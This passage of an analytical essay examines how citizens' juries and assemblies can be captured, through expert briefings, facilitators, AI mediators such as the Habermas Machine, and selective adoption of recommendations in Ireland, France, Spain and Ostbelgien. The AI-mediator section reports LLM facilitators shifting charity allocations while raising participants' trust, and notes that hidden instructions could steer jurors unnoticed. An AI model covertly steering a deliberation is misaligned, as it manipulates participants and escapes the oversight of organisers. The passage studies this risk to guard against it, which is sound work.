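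This method measures attention rather than agreement, since hostile and friendly questions count the same. The recordings also leave out the private discussions at the tables. Some of the overlap may come from experts returning to their own subject, because the question sessions include their answers. Topics raised by women received less attention afterwards than those raised by men, though this comparison rests on only 64 presentations.

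Repetition seems to matter more directly. Müller and colleagues cite a finding that the assembly was more likely to recommend a proposal if several experts had repeated it. Climate Strategies' *It's not what you say about climate change* contrasts this with people who speak from personal experience, who get their credibility from their own story and do best with one simple message. An organiser who wanted a certain recommendation could therefore invite several experts who favour it, and none of them would have to say anything false.

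Müller and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment from March 2021 that gives some reassurance. Researchers divided 70 people into two groups to discuss Covid restrictions online. One group questioned lawyers and social scientists on the first day and health experts on the second, while the other group questioned them in the reverse order. The group that began with the health experts moved towards favouring binding orders over recommendations, but moved back after hearing the lawyers and social scientists. By the end, the sequence of experts had made no systematic difference. But everyone had heard both sets of experts, so the experiment cannot show what happens to a panel that hears only one.

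Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens’ Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies of assemblies and similar bodies. He found substantial evidence that experts influence citizens' recommendations, but he does not consider this a fault in itself, since hearings are meant to influence jurors with good information. Influence tends to become undue when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the selection of experts is opaque or one-sided. Citizens who had plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators were consistently able to reinterpret what experts told them and reach their own judgement. Talking Energy gave its participants a single day on a technical subject, and much of the editing took place out of sight.

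### Comparing the remedies

The usual remedy is a balanced panel of witnesses. This prevents the crudest bias, but someone still has to decide what the sides are. A panel split equally for and against nuclear power might include nobody who argues for using less energy, an option Greenpeace thought the 2007 handouts neglected. All the Scottish witnesses disliked the for-and-against format, mostly because a complex issue has more than two sides. Given the effect of repetition, organisers should count how many speakers will make the same proposal, as well as how many are on each side.

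An advisory group of opponents can find errors that a neutral organiser would miss. Talking Energy had such a group, but it failed. Its members had a few days for each round, their last comments went to the client, and they could not check the final text. The Board thought it reasonable to rely on them to catch errors in their own fields, but not to check the whole package. Giving members a veto would be risky, because any of them could stop a jury by refusing to sign. It would be better to let them add a short objection to the briefing, where jurors would see it.

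Jurors can also call their own witnesses. In the Get to Know Nuclear juries in Australia, jurors heard a first set of speakers chosen for them and then picked others from a list of people who had contributed to a public inquiry. This makes it harder for a convener to exclude a critic, provided the critic is on the list. Letting jurors choose works badly on the first day, when they do not yet know what to ask. They may also pick people who already agree with them, and the process takes time. A quicker option is to let jurors write the questions, as the Finnish participants did. Those participants received no lectures or briefing papers, which may be one reason the order of the experts mattered so little.

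Openly partisan advocates can catch each other's omissions. The Nuffield jury heard them in pairs, and Bagg would use them in oversight juries. A speaker whom the organiser introduces as neutral may get less scrutiny, although the Scottish jurors were suspicious anyway. Relying on advocates works less well when the sides have unequal resources. One Scottish witness complained that industry could produce slick presentations that voluntary groups could not match. A convener could pay for both sides' preparation, but the organisers of the Scottish juries covered only expenses.

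A public log of edits would be the cheapest protection. The Board wanted Opinion Leader to record each change with its date, author, requester and reason. Publishing that record would let opponents check it too, and officials would know that everyone could see their changes. Video recordings can do the same for the witnesses' testimony. A log cannot show facts that were never in the first draft, so it works best alongside an advisory group that can point out what is missing.

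In the Talking Energy case, the log and a final reading by people independent of the client would probably have helped most. More balanced panels would not have helped much, because the organisers did consult both sides. The problem arose when the client decided what to do with their comments.

### When companies hold the evidence

All these remedies assume that somebody independent can check the facts. In 2007 Greenpeace could compare a handout with a published calculation by the government's own advisers. A jury on frontier AI would often have nobody who could make such a check, because the company may be the only one with test results for an unreleased model or records of its misbehaviour.

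An advisory group or an opposing advocate could complain that the briefing contained no test results, but could not know what they would show. A log of edits would be of little use if the company had never supplied a damaging result. The jurors could invite one of the company's engineers, but a citizens' jury normally has no legal power to make anyone attend or hand over documents.

Careful vetting takes several rounds of comments, so the finished briefing may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Shortening the vetting would bring back the conditions under which Newig found undue influence. One compromise is to vet the stable background material slowly, let competing experts present the latest results in person, and record the presentations so that others can check them.

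A more basic need is access to the company's evidence. A government could require a company to show its test results to independent specialists, who would then brief the jury without revealing trade secrets. The jurors would still depend on people they had not chosen, but those people would not work for the company. The specialists would become targets for capture, so they would have to disclose past jobs and funding, and the company should have no say in choosing them.

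A jury could also publish a list of what it asked for and did not receive. Its remit could state in advance how jurors should treat a refusal. For instance, they could assume that the company has not shown its system to be safe. That would give the company a reason to open its files, but only if the company needed something from the jury, such as a favourable verdict before a launch. A company facing a purely advisory panel could refuse and accept some bad publicity.

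## Who runs the discussion: facilitators and AI mediators

After hearing the witnesses, the jurors have to reach a verdict or a set of recommendations. A facilitator usually guides them and is supposed to do it without taking sides. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) distinguish interventions in the process, such as keeping time and making sure everyone speaks, from interventions in the content, such as recommending an option. In practice, decisions about process also affect the content.

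### How a facilitator can tilt a result

The facilitator decides who speaks next. Early speakers frame the discussion for later ones, and a juror called on just before lunch may find that the group has moved on. The facilitator also condenses half an hour of talk into a few lines on a screen, and an objection left out of that summary is hard to raise again the next day.

The wording of proposals matters just as much. After the same conversation, a facilitator could propose that companies "should assess the risks" of a product before release, or that they may not release it until an independent assessor approves. More jurors will probably accept the milder version, so a facilitator keen to reach agreement will tend to choose it, which suits the companies.

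The order of votes can even decide the outcome. Suppose 30 jurors are choosing between a ban on a product, a licence and a voluntary code, and their preferences are as follows:

| Jurors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | Ban | Licence | Code |
| Ten | Licence | Code | Ban |
| Ten | Code | Ban | Licence |

In head-to-head votes, the ban beats the licence by 20 to 10, the licence beats the code by 20 to 10, and the code beats the ban by 20 to 10. If the facilitator holds a vote between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the order of the votes decides the result. Few juries split this evenly, and a single ballot on which everyone ranks all the options would show the tie. But a facilitator can also influence an ordinary close vote by calling it while one side is ahead.

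### Two experiments on discussion leaders

The United Nations Development Programme once organised a national deliberation on economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off Central Africa. The organisers randomly assigned discussion leaders, drawn from public officials and civil society, to the meetings, and some led more than one. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2007), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, used this to measure the leaders' influence, since random assignment meant that leaders were not systematically sent to places that already agreed with them. Differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in the meetings' results, and the results moved towards the leaders' own preferences.

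The figure of a third is an R-squared, the share of the differences between meetings that one can attribute to who led them. It needs careful reading, and Humphreys and colleagues published a separate note on how to interpret it, along with a confidence interval. One reason for care is that an R-squared of this kind is above zero even if leaders have no influence, because meetings with the same leader will resemble each other a little by chance. If k leaders run n meetings, chance alone produces an average R-squared of

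(k − 1) / (n − 1)

With ten leaders and 50 meetings, to take invented numbers, leaders would be expected to explain 9/49, or 18 per cent, of the variation by chance alone. The share also depends on how much the meetings differed. If they all reached similar conclusions, leaders could explain a third of the variation while changing very little, so that figure does not mean that they decided a third of the outcome.

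The researchers asked the leaders for their preferences a week after the deliberation, so the meetings might have shaped the leaders' opinions. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) argue that this is unlikely because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced.

Their own experiment avoided the problem by assigning the moderators' opinions too. In 2007, 107 students on a politics course at Yale University met in 24 small groups to discuss how much written work and what kind of exams the course should have. They then voted by secret ballot, and the result was binding on the whole class. The students did not know they were in an experiment. A graduate student moderated each group and read out three prepared statements, at the beginning, middle and end. Some moderators were neutral, while others argued for one of the options and nodded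 or shook their heads as students spoke.

In groups with neutral moderators, 17 per cent of students voted for one short and one long paper, and the rest preferred three short ones. When the moderator argued for the long paper, its share was about 20 percentage points higher. In the neutral groups, 94 per cent of students wanted a midterm and a final exam, and a moderator who argued for a single cumulative exam reduced that share by about 20 points. Moderators who supported the popular option had a smaller and less certain effect, since most students already agreed with them.

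These are large shifts for such a mild intervention. The moderators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. But their statements contained arguments as well as endorsements. Those who favoured the long paper, for example, pointed out that students could use the short paper as a draft for it. Some students may have been persuaded by this good argument, and the experiment could not separate that effect from deference to the moderator.

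Some groups also had a rule that everyone got a chance to speak once before anyone spoke twice. The rule raised the vote for the less popular option by about 17 points in the first discussion, whatever the moderator did, but had no clear effect in the second.

### What carries over to trained facilitators

Neither experiment tested a well-run citizens' jury. The leaders in São Tomé included officials with a possible stake in the result, and the moderators at Yale openly took sides. Spada and Vreeland note that citizens' juries and deliberative polls use neutral moderators, unlike many local development projects. One of the two researchers saw moderators in Porto Alegre, Brazil, shout at participants and threaten to withhold funding from their projects. Spada and Vreeland also cite a 2009 study by Farrar and colleagues in which moderators expressed no views. In that study, participants' opinions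 did not differ reliably between groups with active and passive moderators.

Training may, however, give facilitators a different shared preference. Spada and Vreeland suspect that professionals with a background in conflict resolution favour consensus and want participants to have a pleasant time. This might explain why groups in deliberative polls, which have moderators, don't become more extreme, while groups without moderators often do in laboratory studies. A preference for consensus can benefit a company even if nobody intends it to, because consensus texts tend to contain the weaker version of each demand.

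Spada and Vreeland suggest asking moderators about their preferences beforehand, warning participants that a moderator may influence them, pairing moderators with opposing views, and assigning moderators to groups at random. Random assignment prevents a lobby from knowing which facilitator to approach, and it spreads different leanings across the tables. It does not help if all the facilitators lean the same way because they work for a firm that wants another contract from the convener. In that case, participants or an independent body need the power to object. Ostbelgien's permanent citizens' dialogue has already replaced a facilitator.

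### How a language model drafts a joint statement

Software can do some of this work. The best-known system is the "Habermas Machine", which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people in Britain. It handles a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in about 15 minutes:

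1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, each trying to express what the members have in common.
3. Another model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings, as if counting an election, and shows the group the drafts that did best.
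5. The members rank these themselves, and then privately write criticisms of the winner.
6. The models produce new drafts using the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms. The members rank these, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The counting method in step 4 matters because a model often produces several versions of the same idea. Suppose it writes three similar drafts in favour of a lower voting age and one against. Three of the five members prefer every supportive draft to the opposing one, but each has a different favourite. The other two prefer the opposing draft. If only first choices counted, the opposing draft would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine instead compares the drafts in pairs, and each supportive draft beats the opposing one by three to two.

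To compare the software with people, Tessler and colleagues made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the software's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges rated the software's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, and this test left out the round of criticism, so a professional might do better. On the other hand, the software used an old and fairly small language model.

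In the other tests, participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. Opinions within groups also converged. In one set, the share of groups in unanimous agreement rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Opinions did not converge in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

The software did the facilitator's work of summarising and wording, but the members never spoke to each other, and it did not check facts or bring in witnesses. Tessler and colleagues say it should be part of a larger process.

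### Newer trials in live discussions

Later experiments put language models into live text chats. Alsobay and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, randomly assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose a city to host a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured one city, but each member saw a selection that made another look better. Some groups had no facilitator, some only a written reminder to share information, some a human volunteer, and some GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which posted a message every 90 seconds. The AI facilitator got members to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active. But neither it nor the human volunteers significantly affected which city the groups chose. This is discouraging for juries, which try to get everyone to speak in order to reach a better decision.

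Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying pattern in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. Their 879 participants met in groups of three and had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between three charities, with $7,200 of real donations at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, yet participants preferred having one. They said it made the discussion more inclusive, although measures of who spoke and how much showed no improvement. The facilitators also shifted the allocations to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, and participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which this happened.

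The analysis of those shifts was exploratory, and five minutes is very short. The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, and a human might have moved the money as much or more. But it shows that participants' satisfaction, which organisers often survey and rely on, is poor evidence that nobody steered them.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) tested an AI facilitator whose instructions had been improved through practice by the researchers' software. It matched an "expert" facilitator on how far participants felt heard and on every objective measure of the group's results, with 25 per cent fewer interventions. The comparison drew on separate studies, so differences between the participants could explain part of the result. Intervening less is still useful in a facilitator, because every intervention is an opportunity to steer the discussion.

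### The case for software

The most obvious advantage of AI mediators is their lower cost. Alsobay and colleagues found that American meeting facilitators typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day. Facilitating an assembly of 100 people at ten tables would therefore cost $15,000 to $30,000 a day. Software could make it affordable to hold more assemblies or run longer ones, which would ease the shortage of time that organisers complain about.

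The Habermas Machine was also faster than the human mediators, writing its statements in seconds while they needed several minutes. It could in principle combine far more opinions than a person could read. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that nobody could do this by hand for a thousand people. Models can also translate, so people who share no language could deliberate together online. Tessler and colleagues warn, however, that models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in languages other than English or in non-standard English.

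A model can follow the same written instructions at every table, and the organiser can keep a complete record of what it wrote. Both are hard to achieve with ten facilitators who have different styles. The 2026 paper also cites a study of Stanford's automated platform by a team that included its developers. On several measures, participants rated the platform's discussions as highly as those with human moderators.

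*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. A jury on AI regulation that announced an AI facilitator in its invitation letter could therefore lose sceptics before the lottery took place, and quotas on age or region would not correct for their absence.

### New openings for capture

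The values built into a model are harder to see than a facilitator's opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, the goal it optimises and the way it combines opinions all reflect choices about what deliberation is for. The Habermas Machine, for example, looks for statements that most people will endorse. Another critic, Volpe, objects that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Whether a model writes such statements depends on its training. A vague statement that everyone could accept might have hidden the Nuffield jury's disagreement over how close to death a patient must be.

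Tessler and colleagues tested their software for political bias in an online assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation had recruited to match the British population. On several subjects, opinions moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers checked whether groups had moved further towards a position when the software's statements leaned that way. The estimated effect was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed a modest bias.

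The consistency that makes software attractive also makes even a modest bias matter more, because the bias can be the same at every table. The biases of different human facilitators can partly cancel out. If 25 facilitators each push their table about five points in a random direction, the average push across the assembly will typically be around 5/√25, or one point. If one model runs all 25 tables and pushes each five points the same way, the assembly moves by five points.

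Google DeepMind developed the Habermas Machine, and all five researchers on the charity experiment worked there. To their credit, they published evidence of steering by models, including Google's own. But a jury on AI regulation that used a model from a company it might regulate would be relying on an interested party to write its sentences. The company could update the model between sessions, and whoever controls its hidden instructions could change them without the jurors noticing. A human facilitator can refuse an improper instruction and report it afterwards, as one of the organisers whom Parry interviewed did. If software follows such an instruction, there is no witness unless somebody reads the logs.

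Summaries become harder to trace as groups grow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that it is already difficult to tell whether a statement based on 1,000 opinions includes some that nobody expressed. They suggest that the software divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, write a statement for each table, and combine these into ten cluster statements, then into one. People could check their own table's statement and follow it through each stage, which makes invented opinions easier to catch, but minority views could be lost. If 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection and are spread evenly, there is one at each table. Every table's statement might reasonably leave out a single dissenter, and the final statement would then omit an objection held by 100 people.

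In the Habermas Machine's small groups, by contrast, the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, equal to the minority's share of the members. The revised statements, written after the minority had read the draft and objected, gave them 36 per cent. A large process would have to send drafts back to every table to keep this protection, and organisers could easily cut that step to save time.

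AI can also stand in for the participants themselves. The Habermas Machine does this in a limited way. A model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, then the real members rank the best ones and can reject them. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further, with AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The argument for this is that AI has made mediation faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention limits how many can take part.

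A representative that follows one person's instructions and reports back is a kind of proxy, and that person can correct it. A panel of characters that a model invents from age, region and education doesn't represent real people who could object. The developer decides what the characters believe and can rerun the discussion until a suitable answer appears. Organisers told Parry that panellists defend the process against attempts to steer it, which invented characters would not do. Such a panel might help to test a briefing paper before real jurors see it. Publishing its conclusions as the public's view would amount to capture, even if they resembled survey results.

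### Auditing the mediator

When people suspect bias, software has a great advantage over a human facilitator because an auditor can run it again. Nobody can repeat the same human discussion with a different facilitator. An auditor who has the original opinions can give them to models from several companies and compare the statements. The auditor can also reverse every opinion, so that supporters become opponents, and check whether the statement reverses too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest using other models as critics, citing a 2022 study in which AI assistance helped people find more flaws in summaries. These checks cost little compared with sending observers to every table.

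Participants can do some of the auditing themselves. The 2026 paper proposes showing them how the software predicts they would rank each draft and letting them correct the predictions. This would also make it easier for someone to misrepresent their opinion to change the result. Rankings limit this, because a person who exaggerates how much they hate a draft can put it no lower than last. People could still lie about the order, and the paper calls for more research on how they might do so.

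Rival models are not fully independent auditors because they learn from much of the same text. They may therefore share a bias, in which case agreement between them would prove little. Their owners also share an interest in how strictly AI companies are regulated. A jury on that subject would be safer with a model that the organiser runs on its own computers, so that no company can alter it during the process, and with published instructions and logs. The jurors should still write or approve each recommendation sentence by sentence, and record any dissent in their own words.

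## What becomes of the recommendations, and how standing councils guard them

Once the jurors have approved their text, they go home and the convener decides what to do with it. The convener's freedom depends on the report's formal power. Most reports, like the Nuffield jury's, are only advice, and a convener can ignore them without explanation. Some governments must reply publicly and give reasons for a refusal. A few reports have led to a referendum, in which voters make the final decision. A verdict can also be binding, as a criminal jury's is and as those of Bagg's oversight juries would be, but few mini-publics have had that power. In Belgium they could not have it without constitutional reform, because the constitution reserves lawmaking for parliament and the government.

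The more power a report has, the harder it is for a government to quietly drop an unwelcome recommendation. But even a referendum leaves the government plenty of room to choose only the recommendations it likes.

### Ireland's 28 recommendations

An amendment to the Irish constitution must pass both houses of parliament and then win a majority in a referendum. Two bodies prepared amendments between 2012 and 2018. The Constitutional Convention of 2012 to 2014 had 66 citizens chosen by lot and 33 politicians. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 had 99 citizens and no politicians. Saintraint attributes the exclusion of politicians to the decision to put abortion on the agenda. The government had to respond formally to both bodies.

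Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, followed up all 28 of their recommendations that required a constitutional amendment. Only three had led to an amendment. The table shows those three and five others.

| Recommendation | Support among members | Outcome by late 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow same-sex marriage | 79% | Passed in 2015 with 62% |
| Replace the abortion clause | 87% against keeping it in full | Passed in 2018 with 66% |
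| End the blasphemy offence as it stood | 61% | Passed in 2018 with 65% |
| Let people stand for president at 21, not 35 | 50% | Rejected in 2015 by 73% |
| Elect at least five members per constituency | 86% | Government refused |
| Strengthen economic and social rights | 85% | Sent to a committee that held no hearings |
| Let citizens trigger referendums | 78% | Government refused |
| Lower the voting age | 52% | Government promised a referendum and held none |

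Walsh thinks two things decided the outcome, which did not depend on the size of the majority among the members. The three successful recommendations all concerned issues on which campaigners and court cases had already created pressure for change. They also suited the government, which disliked untested constitutional wording, new spending commitments and anything that reduced the power of a parliamentary majority. Letting citizens trigger referendums would have reduced that power considerably. The vote on the president's age fits this explanation less well, but holding it on the same day as the marriage referendum took the government little effort.

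A government can also adopt only part of a recommendation. On blasphemy, 53 per cent of the Convention's members wanted to replace the offence with a ban on inciting religious hatred, and 38 per cent wanted to remove it altogether. The government asked voters only to remove it.

Three out of 28 is a harsh measure, because Walsh left out recommendations that needed only an ordinary law or a change in procedure. Farrell (2018), in *What happens after a citizens' assembly*, admits that there has "undoubtedly been some cherry-picking" but points to significant follow-through. He led the research on both bodies, so he knows the record well and has some stake in it. It is also hard to say how much credit the two bodies deserve for the three successes, because the pressure for reform came before them. Walsh thinks the assembly on abortion put abortion on request on the political agenda and helped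 politicians agree on the form of the amendment.

The duty to reply has worked unevenly, and a deadline has little effect if nobody can enforce it. The Irish government has six months to respond to a report, according to Escobar and Elstub (2026) in *Blueprints for Democratic Wellbeing*. But in November 2020, Walsh found that it had still not answered the Citizens' Assembly's recommendations on referendums and fixed-term parliaments, although the assembly had finished in 2018.

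A later assembly, on gender equality, showed how much depends on who drafts the referendum question. It recommended replacing a clause about women's duties in the home with one obliging the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. A parliamentary committee agreed. The government instead proposed that the state should "strive to support" care, and only within families. *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024) reports that 73 per cent of voters rejected this version in March 2024. Glennon doubts that anyone can attribute the defeat to a single cause. The government also never explained what the change would mean for carers, whereas voters in the abortion referendum had known roughly which law would follow.

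### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

In October 2019, President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its carbon emissions by 40 per cent before 2030, and promised that their measures would go forward "unfiltered". They met for seven sessions, where lawyers and technical experts helped them draft, and in June 2020 they approved 149 measures. Macron committed himself to 146. According to *Deliberating on Climate Action* (2021), by researchers who watched the debates, the process emphasised consensus so heavily that it left little room for dissent. That may have made the package look more settled than it was.

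The promise failed once the proposals reached parliament. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, critics complained that the Climate and Resilience law of July 2021 discarded or weakened many of the proposals, and the government gave up a referendum that was to have been one of the Convention's most visible results. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls this a cautionary tale of a state making a promise it cannot keep. A president can promise to submit a text to parliament, but cannot promise that parliament will leave it unchanged. A more modest promise, such as a vote on every measure by a fixed date, would have been easier to keep and to check.

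The members met for the last time in February 2021, by video, to grade the government's response. They gave it 2.5 out of 10 for its chances of reaching the emissions target and 3.7 overall, according to Modern Ghana's *Citizens panel slams French government response*. The grades drew attention to the shortfall, but after that meeting no official body of citizens remained to follow it up.

How much of the package survived depends on how one counts the measures the government altered. The activist group European Alternatives made one count two years after the Convention, and Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) made another in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*.

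| Count | Adopted as written | Adopted in part or altered | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Alternatives, after two years | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

On the second count, France carried out 71 per cent of the recommendations in some form but only 20 per cent as written, so a minister and a campaigner could each truthfully cite a figure in their favour. It is more useful to ask how the measures in the middle column were changed and whether they kept their purpose.

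Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred incentives to regulation. Incentives pay companies and households to change rather than forcing them to, which suited companies that would have faced new rules. But incentives also annoy fewer voters, and the counts alone do not show which motive explains the preference. The government responded better to detailed recommendations than to general ones. Several recommendations had not been part of the established political debate before the Convention, so the government was not simply choosing policies it already had.

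### Which proposals survive

*Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018), the main statistical study of cherry-picking, looks at smaller decisions. It uses official records and 162 interviews to trace 571 proposals from 39 exercises that Spanish local authorities ran between 2007 and 2011. The authorities carried out 36 per cent of the proposals in full. The rest divided almost equally between those they altered or only partly carried out and those they rejected. Only four of the exercises had all their proposals adopted in full.

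The researchers then estimated how each feature of a proposal affected its chances when the other features stayed the same.

| Feature of the proposal | Chance of rejection | Chance of full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Fits existing policy | 24% | 42% |
| Challenges existing policy | 40% | 26% |
| Costs little | 21% | 49% |
| Costs a lot | 44% | 24% |
| Politicians and officials both strongly support it | 20% | 46% |
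| One group or neither strongly supports it | 50% | 17% |

Support within the local government mattered most for whether proposals were adopted. The size and wealth of the municipality had no significant effect. Proposals from well-run exercises, with facilitators, outside consultants and good information, had a 45 per cent chance of full adoption, against 24 per cent for exercises that had none of these. This may be because officials respect careful work, or because an authority that pays for a good process already intends to use the results.

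Most of these exercises were not mini-publics. They included participatory budgets, in which residents decide how to spend part of a town's money, and standing advisory councils. The fieldwork also took place three to seven years after the events, so some officials may have wrongly remembered supporting whatever went ahead. Even so, the results match the Irish and French cases. Authorities tend to adopt proposals that are cheap and familiar and that their own people already want.

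### Telling capture from misreading and delay

Cherry-picking recommendations makes capture easier but does not prove it. A council that rejects an expensive proposal may be protecting taxpayers. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that a powerful group brought about the rejection and that the rejection harmed the public.

Sometimes officials simply misunderstand a recommendation. In German-speaking Ostbelgien, officials said they had to make many choices themselves because there were too many recommendations and the citizens' intentions were not always clear. Some early recommendations there duplicated existing policy or were too vague to turn into law, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). The organisers now encourage citizens to give reasons for each recommendation, so that lawmakers can follow its purpose even if they cannot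 use its wording.

Legislatures are also slow. An Ostbelgien assembly on teaching emotional skills in schools submitted its recommendations on 19 November 2024, and parliament did not complete the procedure until 30 March 2026, according to *Ausschuss II* of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community. The subject was harmless, and nobody seems to have obstructed the process. In Germany, a committee of the federal parliament ran out of time to consider the recommendations of a citizens' assembly on nutrition before the early election of February 2025. The collapse of the government is enough to explain this, though food companies may have welcomed it.

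The direction of the changes is a better clue to industry influence than their number. Honest misreadings should sometimes make a recommendation stricter and sometimes weaker. If either were equally likely, ten misreadings would all favour the same industry about once in 1,000 times (½¹⁰). But officials have their own reasons for preferring weaker versions, which are usually cheaper and easier to administer, so a one-sided pattern justifies investigation but does not prove industry influence. Investigators could then compare the changes with a log of meetings between officials and companies held after the report came out. A convener could help by publishing a record of every change to the recommendations, as an organiser can for the briefing papers.

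Jurors have jobs to return to, so someone else has to read such a record. Ostbelgien has given this work to a standing council.

### How the Ostbelgien model works

Ostbelgien is the smallest of Belgium's self-governing communities, with its own parliament and powers over subjects such as health and education. At the government's request, G1000, a Belgian group that had run a large citizens' forum in 2011, designed a permanent system with international experts. On 25 February 2019, parliament voted to set it up.

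The centre of the system is a Citizens' Council of 24 people, chosen by lot from former members of citizens' assemblies. Under the original rules they served for 18 months, and a lottery replaced eight of them every six months. A permanent secretariat, a small team of parliamentary civil servants, handles the money and logistics. It has an advisory vote in the Council, which is supposed to supervise it. The procedure runs as follows:

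1. Any citizen can suggest a topic. The Council chooses one and writes the question, for which it needs a two-thirds majority. It also decides the assembly's size and length and appoints the facilitator and the experts.
2. A lottery picks 25 to 50 volunteers aged 16 or over who hold no public office, balanced by age, gender, social background and place of residence. The least advantaged groups get more than their proportional share of the places.
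3. The assembly adopts recommendations by consensus or by a four-fifths majority. It records minority opinions and sends them to parliament, but they do not count as recommendations.
4. Members discuss the recommendations in public with a parliamentary committee. Parliament must publicly justify any refusal.
5. Within about a year there is a further debate on progress.

By the end of 2025 there had been seven assemblies, the latest on ageing. The first, on care, led to compulsory councils of residents and relatives in care homes, the public broadcaster BRF reports. The system has also produced new funding to attract young people into nursing. The assembly on housing made 45 recommendations, and the government assessed their feasibility while preparing a new housing law in 2024, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. That law makes subsidised housing more accessible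 to middle-income households.

The school smartphone ban is the best example of what continuity can achieve. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), an assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, a later group argued for a total ban, and that ban took effect in 2025. A one-off assembly could not have returned to the subject. But few of these topics set citizens against a rich and determined opponent, so the system has not yet faced any known serious attempt at capture.

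Parliament has since changed some of the rules. It dropped the requirement that a citizen's topic have 100 supporting signatures, which few topics had reached. It also planned fewer assemblies, five per legislative term instead of one to three a year, because the staff and the Council could not follow up several reports at once. According to Velghe and colleagues, at least one topic per term must now come from parliament's Bureau, the board where all party groups set the parliamentary agenda. BRF reports that the Council chooses between three suggestions and that every party group supported the change. Giving the Bureau this role should make parliament more interested in the answers, but it also returns part of the agenda to the politicians whom the Council was meant to keep at a distance.

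### What insiders told Junius

Between March and May 2023, Junius interviewed 17 people: two of the system's designers, four Council members, ten assembly participants and one employee of the parliamentary administration. He asked how vulnerable they thought each stage was. The designers had thought carefully about capture and had given the Council control of the agenda to prevent it, but most of the other interviewees had hardly considered the risk.

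The Council formally chooses the experts, but the secretariat draws up the list, and the Council had always accepted it. One member explained that the Council meets once a month for a small fee and has no time to do the work itself, so if the secretariat manipulated the selection, it "could be very difficult for us to find out". The administration's employee admitted to sometimes feeling uncomfortable about having so much subtle power. Junius found no sign of bad intentions. Newcomers to politics felt overwhelmed by their role, and experienced staff who treated them kindly ended up leading them.

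The same thing happened after the assemblies finished. The Council was supposed to monitor what parliament did with the recommendations, but it asked the secretariat to do this and report back. Assembly members were meant to present their proposals to parliament, but after months of work many had no energy left. The few who went were mostly older, highly educated men, so the group that met the politicians no longer resembled the region, as the assembly had been selected to do. Some interviewees also trusted the politicians to know which recommendations were workable, which helps relations with parliament but makes cherry-picking harder to detect.

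Two safeguards depend on someone noticing a problem. The Council can ask the Bureau to exclude an assembly member with a conflict of interest, and the Bureau decides after hearing that person. Nobody had ever used this rule, perhaps because no such conflicts had arisen or because nobody had looked for them. The complaints procedure did work when participants and academic observers thought the facilitator, a private consultant, was steering the discussion. He was replaced after a meeting with everyone involved. But the participants described the problem as a poor match between him and the group, and most had never imagined that a facilitator could be corrupt.

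The experts seem less exposed to capture than the staff, because the secretariat mostly invites Germans with no stake in Ostbelgien. This is easy for a small region whose large neighbour speaks the same language. A country regulating a global industry would struggle to find experts whom the industry could not influence.

Few people outside the system followed its work. Journalists had covered its launch but paid little attention to the assemblies' discussions or recommendations. Research in April 2020 found that only half the region's population knew the system existed, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *The Ostbelgien Model*. A duty to justify a refusal in public puts little pressure on politicians if the public is not listening.

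These interviews record perceived threats, not proven capture. Junius recruited whoever was willing to talk, and only one of the 17 interviewees represented the administration. People who enjoyed taking part may have been reluctant to think badly of it. The interviewees' descriptions of routine practice, such as always accepting the list of experts, are probably more reliable than their opinions about what might go wrong, because they had no obvious reason to make the Council look weak.

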